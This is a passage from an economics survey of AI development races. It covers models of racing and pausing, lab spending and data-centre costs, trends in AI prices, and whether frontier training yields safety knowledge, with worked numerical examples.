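Naudé and Dimitri propose that governments pay the second prize through public procurement, by buying advanced systems that meet certain conditions. A government could require limits on a system's autonomy, for instance, or favour systems that assist workers over those that replace them. It could also coordinate the search, as European Union law already allows through "innovation partnerships" between public buyers and the companies they select. One successful AGI could serve everybody, so Naudé and Dimitri think a coalition of governments should lead its development.

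They would combine procurement with a tax on whoever builds AGI, at a rate of

t = 1 − f

where f is a government rating of how friendly the system is, from 0 to 1. In the original example, a tax of 25 per cent halves spending to 10 and lowers the chance of AGI to 13 per cent. At 50 per cent or more, nobody competes. A tax on all effort would discourage careful and careless teams alike, but this one leaves a perfectly friendly AGI untaxed.

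The difficulty is that the government would have to rate a system's friendliness before the system did any damage, since a team whose AGI caused a catastrophe would probably never pay what it owed. If regulators could do this reliably, they could also simply forbid the release of systems that failed.

### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety reduces the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival. They find that when the same total resources are divided among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

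Giving each company more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of companies is above or below a critical number. Below that number, companies can expect to gain from AGI. Above it, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, yet they race anyway. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, Dziuda explains that they race because a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

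A small example, with numbers and a formula for risk that are not from the paper, shows how the sign can change. Suppose that n companies have equal budgets. The winner gains 100 if all goes well, and a catastrophe costs every company 100. The chance of catastrophe, q, equals the share of the winner's budget that went on speed. Before anyone knows who will win, the arrival of AGI is worth

(1 − q) · 100/n − q · 100

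to each company. At q = 25 per cent this comes to 12.5 with two companies, zero with three and −15.6 with eight, so the critical number is three.

The table shows what the companies choose if each unit spent on speed yields a discovery rate of 1 per cent a year and the discount rate is 5 per cent.

| Companies | Risk, budgets of 5 | Average wait, budgets of 5 | Risk, budgets of 50 | Average wait, budgets of 50 |
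|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.9 per cent | 42 years | 21.4 per cent | 4.7 years |
| 3 | 25.0 per cent | 27 years | 25.0 per cent | 2.7 years |
| 8 | 28.4 per cent | 8.8 years | 30.1 per cent | 0.8 years |

When two companies race to build AGI, both expect to benefit from it. If their budgets are small, AGI is decades away, so they spend much of their money on speeding it up. With larger budgets it is close anyway, so they can spend a bigger share on safety. When eight companies race, they would on average be better off if AGI never came. A company that holds back can delay AGI noticeably if budgets are small, but if budgets are large, a rival will build it within months, so holding back gains almost no time and gives up the chance of winning.

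Cutting budgets from 50 to 5 therefore raises the risk with two companies and lowers it with eight. Both changes are modest in this example, and the number of companies matters more. Eight companies sharing a total of 100 spend 29 per cent on speed, while two sharing the same total spend 21 per cent. Dziuda similarly suggests that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and progress.

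Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a company can sometimes gain by committing itself to go slower, because its competitors then slow down too. In the example with two companies and budgets of 50, if one company commits to spending only 19 per cent on speed, its rival cuts its own share from 21.4 to 20.7 per cent. The first company's expected gain rises from 14.6 to 15.1 and its rival's to 17.1. A contestant that held back alone in the rent-seeking lottery was worse off, but here the companies share the danger, so each benefits from any reduction in it. The commitment has to be credible and fairly small. A company that cut its share to 10 per cent would end up worse off.

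By the same reasoning, Bueno de Mesquita is more charitable toward companies that ask for regulation. They may want common limits to relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety, and not only to raise their profits through a joint cap, as in the example based on Chung's model. Bueno de Mesquita also proposes a publicly funded project that puts safety first, which could be a safer route to AGI and lead private competitors to be more careful.

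All this assumes that each company's resources are fixed. That probably fits skilled researchers and advanced chips, which are hard to get quickly, better than it fits money. A cap on computing would differ from a cut in the whole budget, because under a cap a lab could shift staff from one use to the other but could not buy more chips.

Competition can make companies hurry or wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of moving first can lead companies to deploy prematurely, especially when they use similar technology. But a company may instead wait to learn from experiments its rivals pay for, and then too few companies enter.

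### Stopping when a rival might not

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and model the problem with two companies.

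Each company's technology advances steadily until the company stops, which it can do only once. (In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), companies can also choose intermediate speeds.) A company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The hazard depends on the more advanced company and lasts only while that company is still developing. After a disaster, neither company earns anything. If a company is level with its rival and assumes the rival will advance no further, it gains from continuing as long as its profits would grow at a faster rate than the hazard.

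In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the technology itself makes profits grow at a rate of 0.3 per period. A company that pulls ahead also takes market share from its rival, which adds another 0.5 when the two are level. Competing companies therefore continue until the hazard rate, which starts at 0.2, reaches 0.8, the sum of these two gains. This takes about 3.5 periods, by which time there is a 78 per cent chance that a disaster has already happened. If the companies could agree to stop together, they would do so when the hazard rate reached 0.3, after about one period, with a 22 per cent chance of disaster. The additional risk comes entirely from the incentive to take market share.

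When companies can see immediately whether their rival has stopped, every equilibrium ends by the point where the hazard reaches 0.8. At that point, if one company stops, the other will want to stop too, and both know this. No equilibrium ends before about 1.9 periods, which is when a company would stop if its rival had never advanced. Rivalry matters much less in another example, in which better technology lowers production costs. The earliest and latest possible stopping points there are 0.51 and 0.59, so competition can advance the technology only slightly further.

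Delays in learning that a rival has stopped make things worse. A company that stops loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain. Better equilibria also exist, so poor monitoring makes this outcome possible but not certain. With fast enough monitoring, the companies stop in every equilibrium, but they overshoot by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

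Fudenberg and Koh then let each company suspect that its rival will never stop. With very little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster, however good the monitoring. With somewhat more trust, better monitoring can at first do harm, because a company would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped than stop at the same time. In their example with a discount rate of 10 per cent a year and a very high hazard, each company gives its rival an 8 per cent chance of being rational. The companies can stop together if news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will soon follow.

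Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information about how capable each team is was dangerous. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to know whether a rival has stopped. An inspector who could confirm that a company had stopped without revealing how capable it is would be more useful than one who published everything.

### An experiment with safe and unsafe development

Few experiments have tested how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a participant forward one and a half steps, compared with one for a safe choice, and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20 per cent chance of ending it. A participant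 who won or tied could suffer a setback, and the risk grew with their proportion of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent made unsafe choices as often as those facing 60 per cent. A separate test of participants' willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

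In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the other participant had just made one. Participants who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both participants in a pair had just played safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Among participants who had just made an unsafe choice themselves, those who were further behind were estimated to be slightly less likely to make another.

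The experiment also leaves two questions about catastrophic races open. The risk fell only on the participant who took it, so the experiment doesn't show how people act when their choices endanger a rival or a bystander. Everyone competed under the same rules, with no comparison group that lacked a rival, so the experiment can't show how much danger competition adds. The results do fit Fudenberg and Koh's emphasis on what each side believes the other is doing.

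### What an earlier arrival is worth

The models by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, by Naudé and Dimitri, and by Fudenberg and Koh include only the contestants' gains and losses. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with production costs, better technology would make goods cheaper, but only the companies' profits are counted. These models therefore cannot show that labs go further than is good for everyone, because they leave out benefits to consumers, such as a patient being cured a year earlier, and the other people a disaster would kill.

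For society, bringing AI forward is worthwhile if

value of the earlier benefits > added chance of catastrophe × loss from a catastrophe

Suppose that having AI a year sooner is worth 5 per cent of a year's world income, and that a catastrophe would cost as much as 100 years of it. An extra catastrophe risk of 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000, would then cancel the gain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model that separates the shared hazard from other reasons for racing. The works it cites on the broader trade-off between earlier AI and the risk of catastrophe include one by Acemoglu and Lensman, from the literature on regulation, one by Jones and one by Bostrom.

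Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks under what conditions society should continue rapid progress in AI and under what conditions it should stop. The author is Charles Jones, of Jones and Williams. Markus Academy (2023), a Princeton seminar series, summarises his simplest model. A planner decides for how many years to use AI. Each year raises consumption but also adds to the chance of extinction, and the planner maximises the probability of survival multiplied by the utility of consumption. If AI adds growth of g and an extinction risk of δ a year, and consumption starts at 1, using it for T years gives

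e^(−δT) · u(e^(gT))

Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as g/δ, the growth it adds divided by the extinction risk it carries, is larger than the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Suppose this value starts at 6, and AI adds 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent extinction risk each year. The ratio is 10, which is more than 6, so it is right to begin. As people become richer, an extra percentage point of consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose. The value of a year of life therefore rises relative to consumption, and at some point they should stop.

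The planner stops using AI much sooner if the benefit of extra consumption declines faster. If each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount to well-being, the planner uses AI for 40 years, when consumption is 55 times as high and the cumulative risk of extinction is 33 per cent. If the benefit of another unit falls with the square of consumption, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a cumulative risk of 4.4 per cent. At a risk of 2 per cent a year, the ratio is only 5, and the planner never starts using AI in either case.

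In this model, faster growth weakens the case for delay and greater existing wealth strengthens it. Because waiting does not make AI safer, the planner has no reason to pause and resume later. Tom Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*. In August 2025, he reported that his program had missed the best solution in some cases. In a corrected version, pausing is optimal in cases where it was not in the original.

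Delay can also be valuable because people learn while they wait. Suppose that a technology would bring 10 a year, worth 200 in today's money at a discount rate of 5 per cent, but has a one in ten chance of instead causing irreversible damage of 500. Adopting it now is worth 130 on average. If a year of testing would reveal whether it is dangerous, waiting is worth 171, because society could reject the technology if it is. If the year would reveal nothing, waiting only reduces the 130 to 124. If society could undo any damage cheaply, it would do better to adopt the technology at once and learn from using it.

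Bostrom (2026), who helped to model the dangers of racing ten years earlier, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. His reason is that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might cure diseases and slow ageing, and people alive today will die without it. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes Bostrom's reply, "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", to those who warn that building it would kill everyone.

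On this view, the best launch date depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe and how likely people are to die while they wait. Suppose that a successful launch would let people live for 1,000 years, that the chance of catastrophe is now 20 per cent, and that safety research reduces it by a tenth every year. Waiting one year raises the chance of success from 80 to 82 per cent, a relative improvement of 2.5 per cent. Somebody with a 1 per cent annual chance of dying gains by waiting for seven or eight years, until the risk of catastrophe is down to about 9 per cent. Somebody with a 3 per cent annual chance of dying should want the launch now. If ordinary medicine halved the first person's chance of dying, the best wait would be about 13 or 14 years.

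In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. Anyone who also counts future generations will want to wait longer, since those generations would lose everything to extinction but little to a delay. A reply on the paper's behalf in the comments says that this restriction is not necessarily correct. It adds that people's concern for their children favors later dates, while concern for their parents favors earlier ones. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerationism and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

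For many of the values he tries, however, Bostrom's best plan is for society to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, although he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A planner with no rivals could follow this advice, but in a race the lab about to win would have to pause, and every week it waited would give the runner-up time to catch up.

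## What AI spending yields outside the race, 2022–2026

The rule for a corrective tax compares what competing labs take from each other with what their last dollar of spending gives outsiders. To apply it to AI, a government would need to know how much of the labs' spending uses up resources and how much of the benefit reaches people outside the race. Companies do not report either figure directly, but their accounts, data centre costs and AI model prices provide partial information about both.

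### Where a lab's money goes

Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, shows how one frontier lab divides its computing budget. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Only $2.38 billion of this went to running its Claude models for customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access took at most $640 million, while training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion, about two-thirds of the total. A year earlier, that share was about half.

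The third of the spending that went to serving customers was not wasted, since they paid $16.3 billion for what it provided. Some of the other two-thirds would be needed even without a race, because a lab with no rivals would still have to train a model before it could sell one.

A lab's reported loss can far exceed the resources it used. Anthropic's net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Investors can swap these notes for shares, so the notes gained value as the company did. Accounting rules record that gain as a loss for Anthropic. The operating loss was $693 million.

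Adding up announcements can also count the same data centre twice. Tom's Hardware puts the computing deals named in the prospectus at $782 billion to $807 billion through 2036. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are among the suppliers, so some of this money will pay for data centres that already appear in their own capital spending. Some of the amounts are also upper limits, such as the $120.5 billion for Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI, which Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

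High salaries for scarce researchers are partly a transfer, but they cannot account for most of a budget like Anthropic's. Computing made up $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, which left $5.3 billion for pay and everything else. Partner fees and marketing took about 19 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026, or roughly $3 billion, more than the company spent on computing for paying customers. The fees are largely transfers to companies that resell Claude. Marketing uses up resources, and if it only wins customers from a rival, it is contest spending of the kind Tullock described.

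### Resources and profits in a data centre

A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. With the building costs spread over the lives of the equipment and buildings, the total is about $8.5 billion a year, 60 per cent of it for servers. At the electricity prices and usage Epoch AI assumes, power costs about $0.6 billion a year, or 7 per cent of the total.

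Spending on power and construction clearly uses up resources, but part of a chip's price is its designer's profit. The four largest designers of AI chips spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. These figures cover the cost of making the chips, including memory and packaging, but not networking, cooling or buildings. For comparison, Van Nieuwerburgh counted $416 billion of spending by just five US companies in 2025.

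*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, a report on an analysis by the brokerage Bernstein, says that chip factories and memory makers each receive only 3 to 4 per cent of what a data centre costs to build, or $1 billion to $1.2 billion per gigawatt. Yet Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for IT hardware. The hardware money that does not go to chip factories or memory makers pays for networking, assembly, chip design and profit, but these figures do not show how much goes to each. If half of the $30 billion were profit, the resources used would be worth $29 billion, a third less than the $44 billion price.

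Such profits cancel out only when the whole world is counted, because a country that imports its chips loses the money to the chipmaker's owners abroad. Large profits also attract spending by companies that want a share of them. Anthropic already uses chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Designing several competing chips takes more engineers than designing one, although customers may get better or cheaper chips as a result.

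### Training a similar model twice

Companies' accounts do not show how much of their AI training repeats a rival's work. Such repetition can be useful, because a second model gives customers a choice.

Suppose a model has 100 possible customers, whose valuations are spread evenly from almost nothing to 100. Serving each customer costs 10. A single lab earns the most by charging 55, which attracts 45 customers and earns it 2,025 before training costs. Then a second lab trains an equally good model. If each lab decides how much to sell and the market sets the price, the price falls to 40 and 60 customers buy. Each lab then earns 900 before training costs.

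Customers gain about 790 from the lower price and the second lab earns 900, but the first lab loses 1,125. Society therefore gains about 560, before subtracting the second lab's training costs. The second lab will train its model if training costs less than 900, so a duplicate that costs between 560 and 900 is profitable for the lab but a net loss for society. If fiercer competition cuts both labs' price to 10, the second model is worth about 1,010 to society, but its owner earns nothing. The low price of a model therefore does not show whether training a rival to it was worthwhile.

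### How fast AI is getting cheaper

AI companies charge for tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Estimates of how prices have changed differ widely. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at an equal level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures the price of running a whole benchmark, a standard test for AI models, because newer models often use more tokens to answer the same question. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index from 21,024 posted prices and adjusts it for the models' benchmark scores.

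| Source | Period | Price measured | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | April 2023 to March 2025 | Per token, at a fixed level of performance | More than tenfold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Per benchmark, at a fixed score | 5 to 10 times a year |
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Per completed task | About 13 times a year |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Per token, across all models, adjusted for capability | About 40 per cent a year |
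| Zhu | Up to July 2026 | Per completed task, adjusted for capability | Neither a fall nor a rise established |

Much of the difference comes from the choice of models. Gundlach and colleagues used models that were the cheapest at their level or the best at their price, since buyers who want value will choose these. They found that prices fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on a test of knowledge and reasoning and 11.7 on a mathematics test. The estimate for software engineering, 4.7, rests on 13 data points and is compatible with no fall. On the knowledge test, prices fell much faster for strong models than for weak ones, by a factor of 31 in the highest band of scores and 1.7 in the lowest.

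Zhu's index covers everything on sale, including models that few buyers should want. Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model, so prices of the same models fell by only 7 per cent a year. Nearly all of the improvement came from new models that could do more for a similar price, and all of it came in 2025, as the index did not fall between January and July 2026. Even the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability fell by only 37 or 57 per cent a year, depending on the level, which is less than the 80 per cent of a fivefold fall. But buyers seem to choose models that offer better value. Among 56 models on one marketplace in 2025, the adjusted price fell by 86 per cent a year when every model counted equally and by 95 per cent when heavily used models counted for more.

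Zhu's result for completed tasks is a reason for caution about Epoch's figure but does not refute it. Zhu took all the token counts from July or August 2026 and applied them to earlier months, and they cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch's data. Anthropic has since said that Opus 5.5, released in September, costs about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of using the best available model rises by 3 to 18 times a year, because the newest models are larger and reason for longer. When they held the cost of running a knowledge test constant, scores improved only about half as fast. A customer with a fixed budget therefore gains less from frontier research than the record scores suggest.

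### Who makes it cheaper

A cap on frontier training would slow the fall in prices only to the extent that frontier training causes it. To find the causes, Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models, which are published so that anyone can run them. Companies that host such a model compete with each other and cannot charge much more than it costs to run, so a fall in its price should mostly reflect better technology. They divided this fall by the fall in chip costs, about 30 per cent a year, and attributed the remainder to better algorithms. They attributed any additional fall in price among models in general to competition. The factors in the table multiply together.

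| Cause of the annual price fall | Knowledge test | Mathematics test |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| Cheaper chips | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Stronger price competition | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Total | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |

On a logarithmic scale, competition accounts for about 9 per cent of the fall in prices on the knowledge test and 37 per cent on the mathematics test. This part of the fall mostly transfers money from labs to customers, although lower prices also bring in customers who would otherwise have gone without.

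The algorithm figure is whatever the other two causes don't explain, so it may include other things. Gundlach and colleagues compare it with experiments that found a 3.1-fold gain in efficiency after allowing for hardware, but those gains took from 2023 to 2025, or about 1.8-fold a year. Their allowance for chips agrees with the 49 per cent annual improvement in chip performance per dollar given on Epoch AI's data page *Venkat Somala*. But raw computing speed may understate what new hardware does for users. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, partly because memory and the connections between chips also matter.

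Better algorithms can also come from frontier spending or from the companies that follow. In Zhu's data, the new models that moved the index most in September 2025 were GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, and in May they were GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini. All four are small models from OpenAI, a frontier lab. The largest contribution in February 2025 came from DeepSeek-R1, made by a Chinese follower. So frontier labs supply many of the cheap models, but it is unclear whether these would be as good if nobody had first trained the expensive ones. Developers can train a small model on a large one's answers, a technique called distillation, and when they do, the small model's customers also benefit from the frontier training.

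The lag between the best closed models and open-weight models shows how long others wait for a frontier capability. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates that put it between a few months and a year. By November 2025, open-weight models offered the best value on the knowledge test at low and middle prices, while closed models held most of the top scores. Epoch found in 2025 that open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

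If a common rule slowed frontier training, chip improvements and the work of followers would continue to make today's capabilities cheaper, but capabilities that do not yet exist would be delayed. Suppose a new capability costs 100 per task when it first appears and becomes five times cheaper each year. A customer who values it at 20 has to wait a year. If the rule postpones the first version by six months, this customer waits eighteen months and loses half a year of benefits. The loss grows the longer the rule lasts and the more it slows research.

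### What users gain

Prices alone do not show how much customers benefit, and Zhu's index measures neither buyers' discounts nor the value they get from what they buy. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a rough indication of that benefit. It estimates that, for tasks of a length at which frontier models succeed about half the time, the models cost roughly 3 per cent of what a person would.

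The customer saves less than the other 97 per cent, because results have to be checked and some attempts fail. Suppose a person would charge 100 for a task, a model's attempt costs 3, and checking the result costs 10. If half of the attempts fail and a person then has to do the task, the average cost is 3 + 10 + 50, or 63. The customer saves 37, which is still much more than the lab receives. The saving disappears if checking costs 47, which is conceivable for work in which errors are hard to find. In November 2026, Epoch tested six leading models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

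Any gains have yet to show clearly in national statistics. JP Morgan wrote in August that broad productivity gains in the US "remain elusive", according to The Indian Express. This is only weak evidence that users gain little, because earlier technologies usually took 10 to 50 years to affect productivity, according to Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge.

Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, doubts that most users need the best model. In Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?*, he compares labs to makers of ever faster cars, since a top speed of 500 miles an hour matters to almost nobody but racing drivers. He expects being first to matter for cybersecurity, military uses and some advanced research, but expects the effect on the wider economy to depend more on how companies use AI.

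He also questions whether the winner will take most of the market. A social network could dominate because people had to join the one their friends used, but one person can use ChatGPT while another uses Claude, and switching is fairly easy. If he is right, the prize for leading is smaller than investors think, and labs that expect a larger one will overspend like Hirshleifer's horse owners.

Furman makes exceptions for military and cyber uses, where he says what counts is how a country's systems compare with its rival's. These exceptions matter for the question of waste because a purely relative advantage is business stealing between countries, and if both sides spend more, neither gains an advantage. So for the world as a whole, the uses where being first matters most are also the most like a rent-seeking contest. Cyber defence is a partial exception, because software without flaws protects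 its users against everyone.

### Benefits that investors ignore

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the economy, argues that AI investment may be too low. In the model, investment pays for computing power and for research on hardware and software. This allows AI to take over more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest. In the basic version, a planner chooses the investment that benefits consumers most. In an optional version, the planner ignores part of what research is worth to others.

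For example, suppose another dollar of research would return $1.50 to society, but investors ignore 40 per cent of this because it goes to other people. They count only 90 cents, so they do not invest. In the optional version of *GATE*, this gap between private and social returns always leads to too little investment in AI.

This is an assumption rather than a finding, since users of the model set the size of the gap themselves. *GATE* also leaves out market structure and therefore business stealing. If 70 cents of every dollar a lab expected to earn was taken from its rivals, the lab could find the research profitable even though it ignored every outside benefit. The model is still useful in one respect, because it attributes the ignored benefits to research and not to computing in general. A policy that limited chip purchases while subsidising published research on efficiency would fit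 the model better than a subsidy for data centres.

### What AI takes from other uses

AI spending uses resources that could have produced something else, and AI companies can outbid many other users for them. In Epoch's data-centre model, doubling the electricity price would raise annual costs by only about 7 per cent. AI companies would hardly cut back, so households and factories with large power bills would have to do most of the cutting. Thirty gigawatts of data centres would take about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's or 90 per cent of Britain's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

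Higher electricity bills are partly a transfer to power companies, and they are not inevitable. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers and What to Do About Them*, by the US technology think tank ITIF, disputes that data centres must raise household bills. It recommends connecting all projects to the grid faster, including hospitals and housing, instead of restricting one kind of demand. But until new capacity is ready, power used for a training run is unavailable to anyone else.

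AI companies can also outbid universities and hospitals for skilled people. Anthropic earned roughly $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI roughly $6.5 million, according to Epoch's figures from May 2026. Memory has risen from 52 per cent of the component costs of AI chips in early 2024 to 63 per cent. If manufacturers divert production from other kinds of memory, buyers of phones and laptops pay part of the cost of the race.

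### Investors' losses and society's losses

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the US AI sector would need about $3.55 trillion in annual revenue by 2032 to earn a 10 per cent return on its investment, The Indian Express reports. He estimates that investment at about $9 trillion from 2025 to 2032. The consultancy Bain says the industry must find more than $4.2 trillion of new revenue in the next five years. JP Morgan calculates that Nvidia's share price makes sense only if US productivity grows by 3 to 5 per cent a year for ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office expects 1.75 per cent.

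Like Dudley's $3 trillion, these figures concern only whether investors will get their money back. Suppose a data centre uses resources worth 40 and provides services worth 60 to customers, who pay only 30 because competition is fierce. Investors lose 10, but society gains 20. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) describes falling token prices as a threat to the boom. They may be a threat to investors, but they benefit customers. Conversely, a profitable data centre can waste resources if it mainly takes customers from a rival with spare capacity.

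Coyle is reassured by the history of the railways, where trains kept running after the Panic of 1873 bankrupted the owners. The comparison fits only part of the AI build-out. In Epoch's model, the annual cost of servers is 24 per cent of their purchase price, compared with 13 per cent for buildings, because servers have much shorter lives. Servers also make up most of the investment. If AI takes even ten years to raise productivity, today's chips will be obsolete by then, but the buildings, power connections and published knowledge may still be useful.

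Investors' losses can also spread to others. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that a modest fall in demand could cause much larger losses because so much of the financing is debt. Furman expects a disappointing outcome to cause real problems for the credit system, though nothing like the global financial crisis. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant companies could absorb weaker rivals after a crash. Customers would then benefit less from price competition.

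### What a cap would save

The effects of a cap depend on whether it covers only training or all computing. The table shows the likely effects of a cap on training that binds every lab.

| Spending | What society would save | What society would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for new capabilities | Power, construction and chip production | Earlier arrival of new models and of cheaper versions |
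| Training that repeats a rival's work | The same resources | Some price competition |
| Chipmakers' profits | Nothing, since they are transfers | Some funds for better chips |
| Premium pay | Nothing, unless researchers return to other work | Some of their AI research |
| Serving customers | Nothing | Nothing |

A cap on training might not reduce total spending at first. Anthropic had minimum purchase commitments of about $265.6 billion at the end of June 2026, and it cannot simply cancel most of its largest contracts. But it uses the same pool of computing for training and for customers, and says that demand exceeds what it has. If a cap had halved its spending on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, it would have freed about $3 billion of computing. Anthropic used less than that to serve its paying customers, so it could have more than doubled their supply. Savings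 in power and construction would come later, when labs ordered fewer data centres.

A cap on all computing would be far more costly. Customers paid Anthropic $6.80 for each dollar of computing used to serve them, so each dollar cut from this use would, on average, eliminate services worth at least $6.80 to those customers. The duplicated training runs that make a cap attractive could still continue, because a lab that feared falling behind might cut computing for customers before training.

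## Safety knowledge from racing, 2023–2026

A cap on frontier training would cut spending that also helps developers learn something about making AI safe. Where this knowledge benefits people other than the developer that paid for it, it could offset part of the cost of the race. Whether a cap would eliminate this benefit depends on how developers gain the knowledge.

### The case for studying the newest models

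The best-known version of the argument is in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Anthropic gave four reasons for doing safety research on the most advanced models. The most serious problems may arise only in systems with nearly human abilities. Some safety methods, such as having models debate each other so that a person can judge the answer, work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how well safety methods work as models grow. Finally, Anthropic expected that if large models are very dangerous, only work with large models could prove it. *The Checklist*, a later essay on Anthropic's plans, likewise describes the company's safety work as depending largely on its access to frontier technology. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that such research could also speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

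All four are reasons to study a model before building a more powerful one, and they apply equally if every lab builds the more powerful model a year later. Speed matters to a single lab because it would lose its place at the frontier if it slowed down alone. A rule that slowed every lab would let a careful one stay at the frontier without hurrying. The main exception is knowledge that also protects people from models already in use, which is more useful the earlier it comes.

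The case for building stronger models to learn about safety also depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. The case is strongest if the problem is serious but research can solve it. If the problem is easy, new knowledge is worth little because existing methods are already mostly sufficient. If it is impossible to solve, stronger models add danger that no research can remove, and Anthropic said it would then use its findings to warn the world. Developers may not know which situation they are in, since Anthropic warned that an impossible problem could look like an easy one until very powerful systems exist.

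Anthropic has since moved towards slowing down. In November 2026 its head, Dario Amodei, still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. But he also proposed blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Labs would then need the safety knowledge before training or deploying more capable models, whereas in 2023 Anthropic stressed what it could learn from having such models.

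### By-products, dedicated research and study time

Developers can gain safety knowledge as a by-product of building a stronger model and finding out how it behaves. They can also assign people and computing to safety research. Both developers and outsiders can spend more time studying existing models.

A spending cap and a slower pace have different effects. Suppose a lab spends 94 a year on capability research and 6 on safety research, and completes a new model every 12 months. If progress grows with the square root of capability spending, halving that spending lengthens the interval to 17 months.

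| Policy | Months to study each model before the next | New models in four years | Safety spending per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| Cap that halves both budgets | 17 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Cap that halves capability spending only | 17 | 2.8 | 8.5 |
| One new model every 24 months, safety budget unchanged | 24 | 2 | 12 |

Over four years, every restriction reduces the by-products of racing, because developers see fewer new models. But the danger depends on what developers know when they build the next model. By then they have seen the same earlier models under any of these policies, and the restrictions give them longer to study those models.

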